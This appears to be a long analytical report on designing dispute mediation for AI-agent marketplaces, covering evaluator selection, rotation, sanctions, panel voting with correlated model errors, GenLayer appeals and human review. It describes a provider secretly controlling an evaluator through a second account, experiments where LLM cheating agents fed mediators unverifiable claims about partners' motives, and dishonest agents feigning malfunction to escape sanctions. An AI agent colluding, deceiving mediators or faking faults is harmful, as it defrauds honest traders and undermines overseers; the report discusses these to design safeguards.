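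Having the operator appoint the mediator is the easiest method to set up. Unibase's *ERC-8183 Settlement* describes a version in which a central language model scores the work from 0 to 10, and the score determines whether the seller gets paid. Publishing the bias tests matters most with this method because traders have no say in choosing the mediator.

ERC-8183 lets the client appoint the evaluator. The provider can see who the evaluator is and turn the job down, so in a sense it consents, but a small provider that depends on one large client can't really refuse. Drawing the evaluator from a pool takes this choice away from the client.

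The reverse problem is harder to detect. *ERC-8183* describes an attack in which the provider secretly controls the evaluator through a second account. The evaluator approves worthless work, the provider gets the money and the records look normal. A smart contract can check that two accounts are different, but not whether the same person owns both.

One group of developers responded by drawing evaluators at random from those who had put down a deposit. New evaluators had to wait a day to become eligible. This makes the attack slower and more expensive, because the provider has to get its second account into the pool and the draw then has to pick that account for the right job. GenLayer, a blockchain that uses language models to reach decisions, also selects its validators at random.

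In the developers' version of the draw, a larger deposit gave an evaluator a better chance of selection. If one owner's accounts held half the deposits, they would get about half the cases, and the market would be much closer to having a single mediator again. An operator can prevent this by giving each approved mediator an equal chance and checking who owns it.

The draw also has to exclude the parties. The developers' software tried up to five times to find someone who was neither the client nor the provider. If it failed, the job could not go ahead and the system reported that the pool was too small. In the two trials reported in the thread, the pool had only two eligible evaluators and one of them was the provider, so the random draw had to pick the other both times.

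Requiring both parties to agree on a mediator works best when they trade often and the sums are large. For small jobs, each side could strike a few names from a list before the draw. This would let each side avoid a mediator it had good reason to distrust, without letting either side choose the mediator.

### Letting agents vote on a mediator

Two recent experiments let agents design a mediator and vote on it. These were mediators in the game-theory sense, which act on the parties' behalf and do not judge them.

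In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play four games in which each player gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. They told each model to maximise its own points. In the mediation version, every player first proposed a rule for the mediator, such as "cooperate if everyone delegates, otherwise don't". The players then held an approval vote, in which each could support any number of proposals. The winning rule took effect, and each player decided whether to let the mediator make its move.

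Tewolde and colleagues scored the results so that 0 meant universal selfishness and 1 meant full cooperation.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with longer or shorter histories | 0.23 or 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediator chosen by vote | 0.70 |
| Contract chosen by vote | 0.80 |

The contracts set payments between players that depended on how each one moved.

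Voting helped because the group needed only one good proposal. In two of the games, delegating to a proposed mediator was a Nash equilibrium 80–89% of the time, meaning no player could gain by changing its move alone. The figure was about 22% lower in the other two games, largely because particular models made bad proposals. In most settings, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70–90% of the time. The weaker models then sometimes failed to delegate even to a well-designed mediator.

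Near-unanimous votes were possible because a good rule made every player better off. But when a buyer and a seller dispute $40, one side's gain is the other's loss. If sellers outnumber buyers nine to one in a market, a simple majority could choose a mediator that favours sellers. An operator that lets agents vote on a mediator should therefore require a majority in each group.

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) ran a test closer to a real market. Eighteen agents, all using DeepSeek-V3, produced three kinds of goods and bartered them over 200 rounds. An agent could cheat by taking the other side's goods and sending nothing back. Ng and Shen added agents that always cheated: four after round 50, four after round 100 and eight after round 150.

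At the start, the 18 agents proposed and voted on a design for the mediator. The mediator could carry out a trade as offered, split the difference or cancel. When both sides delegated a trade to it, neither could cheat. Honest agents earned a total of 1,556 points with this mediator, compared with 1,209 when they could only talk to each other.

The simulation also included a court, which is much closer to the mediator agents in this report. A victim gave up one point to file a complaint, and an adjudicator checked it against a public record of trades. A guilty agent lost five points, and its victim received three. Honest agents earned 852 points under this system, far fewer than with no mechanism.

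Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to the filing fee and the fines for false complaints, which discouraged victims from complaining. This may be part of the explanation, but the court was already behind, at 206 points to 318, in the first 50 rounds, before any cheating agents had arrived. Something else must have reduced trade, or the difference was partly luck, which can't be ruled out because Ng and Shen ran each condition only once.

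Ng and Shen also tested attacks on the mediated market by giving the cheating agents a language model and trying six sets of instructions. In the most damaging version, the agents cited real trades and added claims about motives that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. This cut honest agents' earnings by 13.3%, while the first version of the attack raised earnings by 14%. Ng and Shen think the attackers in the first version accidentally helped the market by trading more, but with single runs, changes of this size could also be chance.

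The experiments support preventing disputes where possible. In the invented market, an escrow that releases the file and the money together would stop either side from keeping both. The experiments don't show that agents can choose a good mediator, because the attackers targeted the traders and not the mediator, which could only follow a fixed rule.

The vote in the marketplace simulation also took place once and bound the agents for all 200 rounds. This was fairly safe because the mediator had three possible actions and no discretion. A mediator agent that weighs evidence could get worse after an update or become easier to fool as traders learn its habits. Its appointment should therefore expire unless it wins a new vote or passes a new set of tests.

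### What rotation can limit

Suppose the invented market replaces its single mediator agent with ten, each equally likely to get any dispute. If an attacker has corrupted one of the ten, that mediator handles about 100 of the 1,000 daily disputes, instead of the full 1,000 it would handle as the only mediator.

Rotation doesn't reduce the average number of cases that a corrupted mediator handles. A permanent mediator picked at random from the same ten would have a 10% chance of being the corrupted one and deciding every case, whereas rotation is certain to give the corrupted one about 10% of cases. Rotation is usually better, because a market can survive 100 suspect rulings a day more easily than 1,000. It also makes corruption less attractive, since an attacker can't be sure that a particular case will reach its mediator. A trader with many disputes will still get the corrupted mediator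 eventually, and the chance of getting it at least once in ten disputes is about 65%.

Perhaps the most useful advantage of a random draw is that the operator can compare the mediators' rulings directly, because all ten should receive a similar mix of cases. Suppose nine of them rule for the buyer in 40% of cases and the tenth in 60%. With 100 cases each a day, chance would typically move a mediator's daily figure by about five percentage points, so a 20-point gap would stand out after one day. A five-point gap would take 16 days to stand out as clearly. If buyers could choose the mediator, the operator could not make this comparison, because a high rate might only mean that buyers with good cases preferred that mediator.

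None of this works if all ten mediators run on the same model. They would share any bias against one company's sellers, so comparing them with each other would not reveal it. They would also have the same self-preference.

Using different companies' models helps less than one might expect. ThoughtProof, which builds software for checking AI output, tested models from three companies on 50 hard cases and reported the results in the ERC-8183 thread. The models disagreed on ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most lenient, while GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek were almost equally strict. ThoughtProof concluded that the three models provided only two levels of strictness, but acknowledged that ten disagreements are very few and that it had written the cases itself.

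Neither *CoopEval* nor the marketplace simulation rotated the mediator, and the ERC-8183 trials had too few evaluators to show the effect of rotation. The case for rotation among language-model agents therefore rests on arithmetic and on general experience with concentrated power. These are still strong reasons to use rotation to limit the damage from one corrupted mediator, but these experiments did not test whether it makes rulings more accurate.

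### Consistency and context

The main drawback of rotation is that similar cases can end differently. In one ERC-8183 trial, a provider submitted a report on a data-processing job, and the evaluator rejected it after scoring the provider's account instead of the work. The account got 58 out of 100, mostly because it lacked a track record. The developers had just created it for the test.

The developers agreed that an evaluator that checked the work would have reached the opposite verdict. Evaluators were drawn at random, so neither side could have known which kind it would get. The developers responded by letting evaluators publish their methods. This is better than secrecy, but it doesn't help much because parties to a random draw can't act on the information. The operator should give every mediator in the pool the same rules and remove any that don't follow them.

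Shared rules won't remove all the variation between mediators. If the mediator had been chosen at random from the two models that differed most on the Kleros disputes, a customer's chances would have depended heavily on luck. Before adding mediators to the pool, the operator can test them all on the same old disputes and leave out any that differ sharply from the rest without a good reason. The operator should not insist on perfect agreement, because mediators that always agree probably share the same mistakes.

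A losing party may also try to get a second draw by filing the same complaint in different words. The market should detect repeat complaints about a job and return them to the original case. Any further review should come through an appeal.

Context is easier to preserve. Suppose the buyer and seller agents in the translation dispute trade every week. One mediator rules that "Quick-Fit" is a trademark. A month later another mediator, which has not seen that ruling, decides that it is an ordinary description, and the seller loses for having followed the first ruling. To prevent this, one mediator should handle each case from start to finish, and the mediator in their next case should receive any earlier rulings between the same parties. As in Stone's draft, it could depart from those rulings if it explained why.

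To keep mediators replaceable, the market has to store records of past disputes where every mediator can read them. If the only record is in one mediator agent's memory, that agent becomes very hard to replace, whatever the terms of its contract. For the same reason, a mediator should have no say in who joins the pool of mediators, when its own term ends or what the rules are.

Changes to the pool also need safeguards, because an operator could replace the mediators just before an important case. The developers in the ERC-8183 trials built a two-day delay into the step that connected their pool of evaluators to the payment system. A market could similarly announce changes of mediator in advance and apply them only to disputes filed afterwards.

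The operator should also practise replacing a mediator before it has to. It could send a random 5% of cases to an otherwise idle standby mediator. In the invented market, that would be 50 disputes a day, enough to show within a week or two whether the standby can read the records, apply the rules and deliver rulings on time.

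## Requiring a vote before severe sanctions

Replacing a mediator agent stops it from doing more damage but does not give a wrongly removed trader its business back. For sanctions like removal, the operator can require a vote by a panel of several agents that decide the case together. The protection this gives depends largely on how often the panel's members make the same mistakes.

### A ladder of sanctions

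Most misbehaviour doesn't call for removal. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) sets out a ladder of sanctions for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. An agent first gets a warning, and further violations bring a limit on how often it can act, then the suspension of some privileges, and finally a ban. Colluding with other agents moves an agent up the ladder faster than submitting a bad entry does. Only violations within a set period count together, so an agent that makes occasional mistakes should stay at the bottom.

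Escalating penalties worked well in the simulation by Pitt and colleagues, but offenders there could reform after a penalty. A language-model agent may keep no memory between sessions, so it can break the same rule an hour after a warning without knowing it had received one. Even a ban may not deter an agent that can easily return under a new name.

Johnson therefore relies on containment as well as deterrence. The software enforces each sanction, so a seller agent limited to ten jobs a day can't take an eleventh, whether or not it remembers why it was limited. Agents and the people who run them can look up the agents' current sanctions. At the higher levels, the protocol also notifies whoever runs the agent, who can pause it and fix the problem.

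In an agent market, that notice would go to the principal. It should probably go out with the first warning, since the principal may be the only one who remembers it. A ban should apply to the principal's account as well as the agent's name.

Some agents break rules because of a malfunction rather than dishonesty. Suppose an update makes a seller agent garble accented letters, and it delivers 50 ruined translations in an hour. If sanctions depended only on the number of violations, the agent could be removed the same day. Johnson's protocol instead quarantines a broken agent. Its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue, but it does not move up the ladder of sanctions. If nobody repairs it in time, the ordinary sanctions apply.

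The protocol treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and a consistent bias, such as always approving bad entries, as a sign of manipulation. A dishonest agent could presumably add some random errors to look broken, so a market should also limit how many jobs a quarantined agent can take.

Johnson simulated the protocol with 100 scripted agents over 500 rounds, running each of two scenarios 30 times. No agent committed enough violations to trigger even the lowest sanction, and switching sanctions off changed nothing. Either the voting system had already reduced the influence of bad agents, or the thresholds were too lenient.

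The results nevertheless list serious sanctions against 3.3% of honest and broken agents in one scenario and 6.8% in the other. The same percentages appear for the runs with sanctions switched off, so they can't be rates of real sanctions. Johnson accepts that the ladder is untested, so the older simulation by Pitt and colleagues is better evidence for graduated sanctions.

### Which sanctions need a vote

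A vote is worth requiring when a mistaken sanction would be harmful and hard to reverse. In the invented market, the operator could divide the decisions like this.

| Sanction | What a mistake costs the seller | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Almost nothing, because the market can delete it | The mediator agent |
| Limit of ten jobs a day for a week | Some lost sales | The mediator agent |
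| Suspension for a month | A month's sales and perhaps some regular customers | A panel |
| Loss of a $500 deposit | $500, unless the market holds the money until any appeal is over | A panel |
| Removal | Possibly the whole business | A panel, then a person |

Under the market's rules, a person decides accusations of fraud, and the panel can only screen out weak ones beforehand.

An agent may keep doing harm while the panel votes. If a seller agent is sending buyers infected files, the mediator agent should be able to block the seller from taking new jobs immediately. The block should end after a day unless the panel votes to extend it. Without this limit, the mediator could suspend any trader indefinitely by treating the case as an emergency.

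### The jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published the classic argument for deciding by vote. If voters err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

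In the invented market, the mediator agent is right 80% of the time. Suppose a panel has five members, each also right 80% of the time, whether the accused agent is innocent or guilty. A majority sanctions an innocent agent if at least three members err. There are ten ways to choose three members out of five, and the chance that only those three err is 0.2³ × 0.8², or 0.512%, so the chance that exactly three err is 5.12%. Adding the 0.64% chance that exactly four err and the 0.03% chance that all five do gives a 5.8% chance that the panel sanctions an innocent agent.

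If a sanction needs four votes, the panel sanctions only 0.7% of innocent agents. But it also spares 26% of guilty agents, because two or more members believe them.

The results change if the members often reach the same judgement for the same reason. Suppose that in half of all cases they effectively share one judgement, perhaps because they all misread the same kind of log, and that in the other half they err independently. The figures below all follow from these invented assumptions.

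| Votes needed | Innocent sanctioned, independent errors | Guilty spared, independent errors | Innocent sanctioned, half shared | Guilty spared, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 26.3% | 10.3% | 23.1% |
| 6 of 11 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 10.6% | 10.6% |

The members share a judgement in half of the cases, and that judgement is wrong 20% of the time, so shared errors alone produce wrongful sanctions in 10% of cases. Enlarging the majority panel cannot bring the rate below that. The vote is still better than leaving the decision to one member, but it protects much less than the theorem seems to imply.

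If errors are independent, requiring four votes instead of three protects about 5 more of every 100 innocent agents from sanction but lets about 20 more of every 100 guilty ones escape it. If half of the accused are guilty, the stricter rule is worthwhile when a wrongful sanction is more than four times as bad as a missed one. This is plausibly true of removal, because a guilty agent that offends again will face another vote, while a wrongly removed seller may be out of business. The stricter rule is harder to justify for a month's suspension.

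### How often models make the same mistakes

In this simple model, the share of cases with a shared judgement equals the correlation between two members' errors. A correlation of 0 means that one member's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 means that they always err together. Researchers have measured this correlation for real AI models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most useful measurement for panels. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39.

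A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into a number of independent votes. For *k* members with an average error correlation of *r*, it is

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 effective votes. Five judges provide almost two, and no number of judges with that correlation could provide more than 2.6. At the same correlation, the invented panel would impose wrongful sanctions in 11.3% of cases if three of five votes were required and 8.2% if four were. These figures are rough because real errors probably don't divide neatly into shared and independent cases.

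All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. An operator should therefore not treat a five-to-none vote to remove a seller as almost certainly correct.

Some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but this probably explains only part of the result, and not most of it. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges still provided only 2.7 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation of their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

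The panel also scored only slightly higher than its best member on the main set of items (72.0% against 71.8%), and lower on two others (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) similarly reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

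An operator can choose the best single model only if it has cases with known answers to test models on. If it does, a panel may make worse decisions than that model. But relying on one model would leave the market exposed if somebody found a way to manipulate it, which is a reason to use a panel even if it is less accurate.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Such models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they do make are harder for another model to catch.

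Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge marks wrong answers as right when it would have made the same error. A panel could confirm a false accusation in the same way. If the agent that reported the seller misread a log, panel members running on similar models may misread it too, and their votes will look like independent confirmation.

Models' errors can be even more strongly correlated when they judge uncertain events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Deciding whether an agent broke a rule is more like reading a text than forecasting, so 0.39 is probably a better guide for a panel.

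### Choosing panel members from different families

Using one model from each company in the vote makes errors slightly less correlated. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of models from a set of 15 on true and false claims. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26.

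However, the pairs accepted nearly as many of the same false claims as before. The share fell by about one percentage point with that probe, and with another it was half a point higher for mixed pairs. The reason is that shared errors depend on accuracy as well as correlation. If two members each have an error rate of *p* and their errors have correlation *r*, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

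For the invented panel, with an error rate of 20%, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers that chance from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and reducing the error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. The operator should therefore not add a weak model to a panel just because it comes from a different company.

In Kohli's tests, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair. An operator can't tell from the models' names how independent they are, so it has to measure their errors on its own cases.

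Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial way to do this without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a claim and its opposite separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they share an error. A market could ask panel members in separate sessions whether a seller faked its test results and whether the results are genuine. In the experiments, this check exposed 30–78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers, depending on the case and after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It can't expose models that are consistently wrong, such as those that call genuine results fake in both sessions.

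### Conformity and the lone dissenter

Agents on the same model can behave alike even when they have plenty of alternatives. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, more than half of the agents, which had to create something impressive, chose one of two kinds of program. The agents could talk to each other, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects less uniformity in real use, where agents have different instructions and histories and don't all run on Claude.

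If a panel consists of five copies of one model, giving them titles such as "accountant" and "engineer" may change how they write without changing which evidence they overlook.

Panels can also fail when one member has decisive information that the others lack. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four agents had pointed to the wrong option, but individual agents also held facts that nobody else had and that should have shown which option was right. The agents discussed the case and then voted. Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each model.

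Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups using the other models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time. Agents in the groups either failed to mention the decisive fact or abandoned it once the others seemed to agree.

The comparison with a single agent is encouraging because it suggests how to avoid the failure. The groups did badly because Anthropic had divided the evidence between them. An operator can give every panel member the whole file, including the order, the logs and the accused agent's reply. It should not have one member examine the payments and another the messages before a vote. Even then, one member may notice something that the others missed, so the panel needs a way to take that member seriously.

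### Voting before or after discussion

In Anthropic's groups, a vote before any discussion would probably have picked the wrong option too, because the shared facts favoured it. Discussion is necessary when members hold different evidence, but when they all have the same evidence, it adds less and gives them a chance to copy each other.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared voting with consensus in groups of three agents, all running on the same small Llama 3 model. Some groups talked until enough members agreed, while others talked for three rounds and then voted. On murder mysteries, the task closest to judging misconduct, the voting groups were right about 55% of the time on average. The consensus groups were right about 28% of the time, slightly less often than a single agent that reasoned step by step. On questions of factual knowledge, consensus did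 a little better than voting.

When Kaesberg and colleagues increased the discussion before the vote from one round to ten on another reasoning task, accuracy fell slightly, apart from a jump at the tenth round. Having every agent draft its own answer before seeing the others' improved results by about 3.3%. The study used old, small models, and current ones may discuss evidence better, though most of the models in Anthropic's experiment still deferred to an apparent consensus.

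Keeping votes secret until everyone has voted is a simple safeguard. In Johnson's simulation, revealing them early cut the share of accepted entries that were good from 82.6% to 74.4%, and from 80.7% to 72.1% in the more hostile scenario. No other mechanism in the protocol made as much difference. The effect was this large partly because ten of the 100 agents had instructions to copy the voter with the best reputation. But hiding votes has almost no downside, so it is worth doing even without strong evidence.

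The same simulation gives some support for voting in general. When one agent with a high reputation decided every case, 69.0% of accepted entries were good, or 62.1% in the more hostile scenario. With a simple majority vote, the figures were 79.1% and 74.0%. The simulation used scripted agents, so it could not show what happens when honest members share a language model's blind spots.

Johnson also gives more voting weight to agents with a better reputation, which improved accuracy by 3.2 points in the milder scenario and 6.9 in the other. An agent gains reputation by voting with the final decision and loses it by voting against it. On a panel that decides sanctions, a member would therefore lose reputation for being right when the rest of the panel was wrong. The operator should score members only on cases that somebody has checked independently.

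Under a sensible procedure for the invented market, each member would read the whole file, write down its findings and vote in secret. If the vote is not unanimous, the members exchange references to the evidence, without saying how they voted, and vote in secret again. The operator keeps both sets of votes. If second votes often turn against the accused without anyone citing new evidence, the discussion is producing conformity and the operator should drop that step. Nobody has tested this exact combination, but each part follows from one of the experiments.

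The members should also be able to answer "not proven". Kaesberg and colleagues found that groups did best on reading questions whose answer was missing from the text when every agent had to agree. If the evidence in a sanctions case doesn't provide an answer, no sanction should be imposed.

### GenLayer and Internet Court

The blockchain GenLayer already combines random panels, secret votes and appeals. It settles questions that ordinary software can't, such as whether a piece of work met its description. Validators make the decisions. According to GenLayer, each validator puts up a deposit and has access to a language model.

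One validator, the leader, works out a result. The others work through the case independently and submit encrypted votes, which they reveal only after voting has closed. If a majority agrees with the leader, the network accepts the result. If not, another validator takes over as leader. If no leader wins a majority, the case ends as undetermined.

Before an accepted result becomes final, anyone can appeal it for a limited time by paying a bond. Appellants get a reward if they win and may forfeit the bond if they lose. The number of validators doubles with each round of appeal until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part, and the last round is binding.

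GenLayer's documents appear inconsistent about who hears an appeal. The overview describes "a fresh, larger validator set", and the explanation of the appeal period also mentions a new set. But in *Appeals Process*, the new validators join the original group. The overview and *Appeals Process* have the same date, so neither replaces the other.

The appeals page, the most detailed of these documents, resolves most of the conflict by describing two steps. First, new validators alone decide whether to reopen the case. If they do, a new leader produces a new result, and the original and new validators vote on it together. GenLayer's *Transaction execution* is consistent with this, since it says that an appeal leads to another vote and that a successful appeal sends the case back to the start.

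This gives the original members a lot of influence over the first appeal. Suppose all five members of the original panel voted for a wrong ruling and stand by it. If doubling the panel means adding five new validators, the new ones can at best force a tie. If the original vote was four to one, all five new validators have to side with the dissenter to reach a majority of six. The original members may change their minds when they see a new result, and later rounds dilute their votes, but a seller appealing against removal would still have a better chance with a panel of only new members. Johnson's protocol excludes the original reviewers when an agent disputes an accepted entry, and a market should do the same.

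The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports that GenLayer's system is now part of an open standard, launched on 10 July, that links existing tools for agents' identities, contracts, payments and disputes. GenLayer handles disputes alongside UMA and Kleros, the service whose cases appeared in the tests for bias. The standard is meant to let two agents make a deal, put money in escrow and settle a disagreement without any human. The Sociable discloses a commercial link to one of the companies in the story.

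Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026) lists an early version of the software, from March, that ran on a test network. If both parties agreed on the outcome, the case closed immediately. Otherwise, an AI jury on GenLayer chose party A, party B or "undetermined". These three options suit a dispute over who gets an escrow payment better than a decision about sanctions, which must also set the severity of the penalty.

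### Whether more AI votes amount to an independent appeal

GenLayer bases its design on Condorcet's theorem and describes its validators as running diverse models. Random selection prevents a party from choosing its judges, and secret votes prevent validators from copying each other. But neither makes the models' errors independent, and the measurements above suggest that different models make many of the same errors.

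When the invented panel needed three votes of five for a sanction, it wrongly sanctioned 12.9% of innocent agents, and 10 of those 12.9 percentage points came from cases in which the members shared one wrong judgement. If every new member of a larger appeal panel shares it too, about 78% of the wrongful sanctions will survive, however many members that panel has. If the first panel needs four votes, about 97% will survive, because the stricter rule has already removed most of the mistakes that more votes could correct.

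These percentages depend on the assumption that the new members make exactly the same errors as the old ones, which is too pessimistic for models from several companies. The direction is probably right, though. An appeal to more AI votes works best against random mistakes, a corrupted panel member or an unlucky draw, and helps least when a seller lost because language models in general tend to misread its kind of evidence.

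The bond doesn't solve this. GenLayer rewards appellants when the larger panel agrees with them, so a seller who is right about something that most models get wrong will lose the appeal and possibly the bond. Other sellers may then decide not to appeal in similar cases, and the operator could mistake the drop in appeals for better rulings.

More AI votes therefore provide a useful second opinion but not an independent appeal. An appeal becomes more independent when the new decision-maker gets evidence the first panel lacked or makes different kinds of mistakes. Software that compares two postcodes would be enough in some cases. People can provide that independence in others, since Kohli estimates that a panel of people provides about twice as many effective votes as the nine models did, though this estimate treats the people as interchangeable. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project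 to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* reports that in October 2026 the chief executive of Circle, a company that issues digital currency, outlined a planned system in which AI jurors and human arbitrators would review disputed work by agents, but he did not describe it as already running.

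## Setting up an appeal to a human

A human reviewer can provide the independence that a second AI panel lacks. How much work this takes depends on when the reviewer gets involved. An operator can have someone approve every ruling before it takes effect, hear appeals from parties who object, or audit a random sample of rulings.

### The workload under each arrangement

Suppose the losing parties in the agent market appeal half of the 200 wrong rulings each day and 5% of the 800 right ones. These invented rates give 100 + 40 = 140 appeals a day. Each appeal takes 15 minutes, compared with ten for a fresh dispute in the earlier example, because the reviewer also has to read the ruling and the objection to it. The total is 35 hours, or a day's work for about five people.

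| Arrangement | Rulings a person reads each day | Hours of work | Wrong rulings among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every ruling | 1,000 | 250 | 200 |
| Hear appeals | 140 | 35 | 100 |
| Audit a random 5% | 50 | 12.5 | About 10 |

Appeals make the best use of reviewers' time because the losing parties look for the errors. About 71% of the appealed rulings are wrong, compared with 20% of all rulings. But the other 100 wrong rulings never reach a human reviewer. Even if the reviewers were perfect, an operator that counted only overturned rulings as errors would conclude that its mediator agent was right 90% of the time.

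An audit corrects very few errors but gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. An estimate from one day's sample of 50 could easily be off by 11 percentage points either way, but pooling 20 days of samples reduces that to about 2.5 points. Running appeals and an audit together takes under 48 hours of work a day, less than a fifth of the time needed to approve everything.

The 5% is the most important number here. If losing agents also appealed half of the right rulings, they would create 500 appeals and 125 hours of work a day.

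### A person who signs every award

The American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR) has a person approve everything its AI drafts. In November 2025 it announced that its AI Arbitrator was ready for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025).

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) require both sides to consent. Each side files its arguments and evidence, the AI summarises them, and the parties can comment on the summaries. The AI then drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator can approve the draft, or edit or rewrite any part of it, before signing the award. The award is normally due five business days after the parties' deadline for comments.

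Filing a claim costs $2,500, more than 60 times the price of the translation job. The platform takes only claims for money and offers no binding arbitration in California, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes*.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* explains that the parties never see the draft award or the AI's analysis of the key issues. Keeping the draft private presumably makes it easier for the arbitrator to depart from it, since the loser can't demand a defence of every change. But outsiders also can't tell whether the arbitrator changed anything. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes a Canadian decision that set aside an award for relying too heavily on AI, and raises the question of how anyone would notice such reliance when the award contains no obvious fabrications. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators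 Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that it is unsettled how much automation the century-old US federal arbitration law allows. An operator that uses this arrangement should keep both the draft and the final ruling, and publish how often its reviewers change the outcome.

A mediator agent should have no influence over who checks its work, so an appeal system should not copy the association's way of picking the reviewer. The association's AI Arbitrator selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster, although either party can object and get a replacement. A random draw would avoid this problem and is easy to run.

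The association advertises 20–25% faster resolution and cost savings of 35–45%. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article from a law firm, quotes the same percentages but reports that the system had not issued any awards as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The percentages therefore probably began as estimates, and they don't measure whether the awards are right.

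The association has since opened the system to commercial cases. In March it launched a simulator that gives one party a simulated decision based on that party's own submissions (American Arbitration Association, 2026). A similar tool could help a seller decide whether to file an appeal. It would probably overstate the seller's chances, though, because Suttle and Lillis found that many models change their rulings after being given only one side's case.

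Having an arbitrator approve the draft award does not replace an appeal. Once the arbitrator has signed, a party has ten business days to ask for corrections to clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator cannot revisit the decision itself. If the arbitrator overlooked any other mistake in the draft, the losing party can only go to court, and US courts set awards aside only on narrow grounds.

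### A person who hears appeals

A fictional system offers a clearer example of human appeals between agents than any system in operation. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a form of government for economies of agents, with separate branches to make the rules, do the work and judge it. Difficult cases go to a "Judicial DAO". (A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that runs itself through programs on a blockchain.) In a constructed scenario, a panel of three people has 72 hours to decide and can read the agent's log.

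The deadline and the access to the log are worth copying. Using three reviewers for every case in the invented market would triple the reviewing time for 140 appeals a day, from 35 hours to 105. If each appeal used its full 72 hours, 420 would be open at any time. A panel of three makes more sense for removals, where one reviewer's mistake could close a business. The scenario is invented, so it doesn't show that three people could settle real cases that quickly.

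A person on the panel doesn't guarantee human review. *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025), a draft standard that expired in April 2026, recommends mixing AI and human judges. Its sample award comes from two AI judges and one person, so the AI judges could outvote the person every time.

The system that Circle outlined in October 2026, with AI jurors alongside human arbitrators, could have the same weakness. EconoTimes, which reports that the plan also includes staking, does not specify whether the human arbitrators would make the final decision.

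### Which rulings can be appealed

A trader should always be able to appeal a suspension, a removal, the loss of a deposit or a damaging finding on its record, because the harm these cause depends little on the price of the job.

Human review is harder to justify for small payments. At the $30 an hour assumed earlier, a 15-minute review costs $7.50, but if the seller in the translation dispute appeals over the three "Quick-Fit" pages, only 30 cents is at stake. The Legal Context Protocol draft calls dispute resolution after a failure uneconomic for high-volume, low-value trade, which is plainly true of a single appeal like this one.

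One solution is to set a minimum value for appeals. Suppose that 60% of disputes in the invented market involve less than $20, and that errors and appeals are equally common at every price. A $20 minimum would remove 84 of the 140 daily appeals and cut the work to 14 hours. But it would leave 120 wrong rulings a day without a remedy, all of them against traders in cheap jobs, who are probably newer and poorer than the rest. A dishonest buyer could also exploit the minimum by splitting a $100 order into ten $10 ones.

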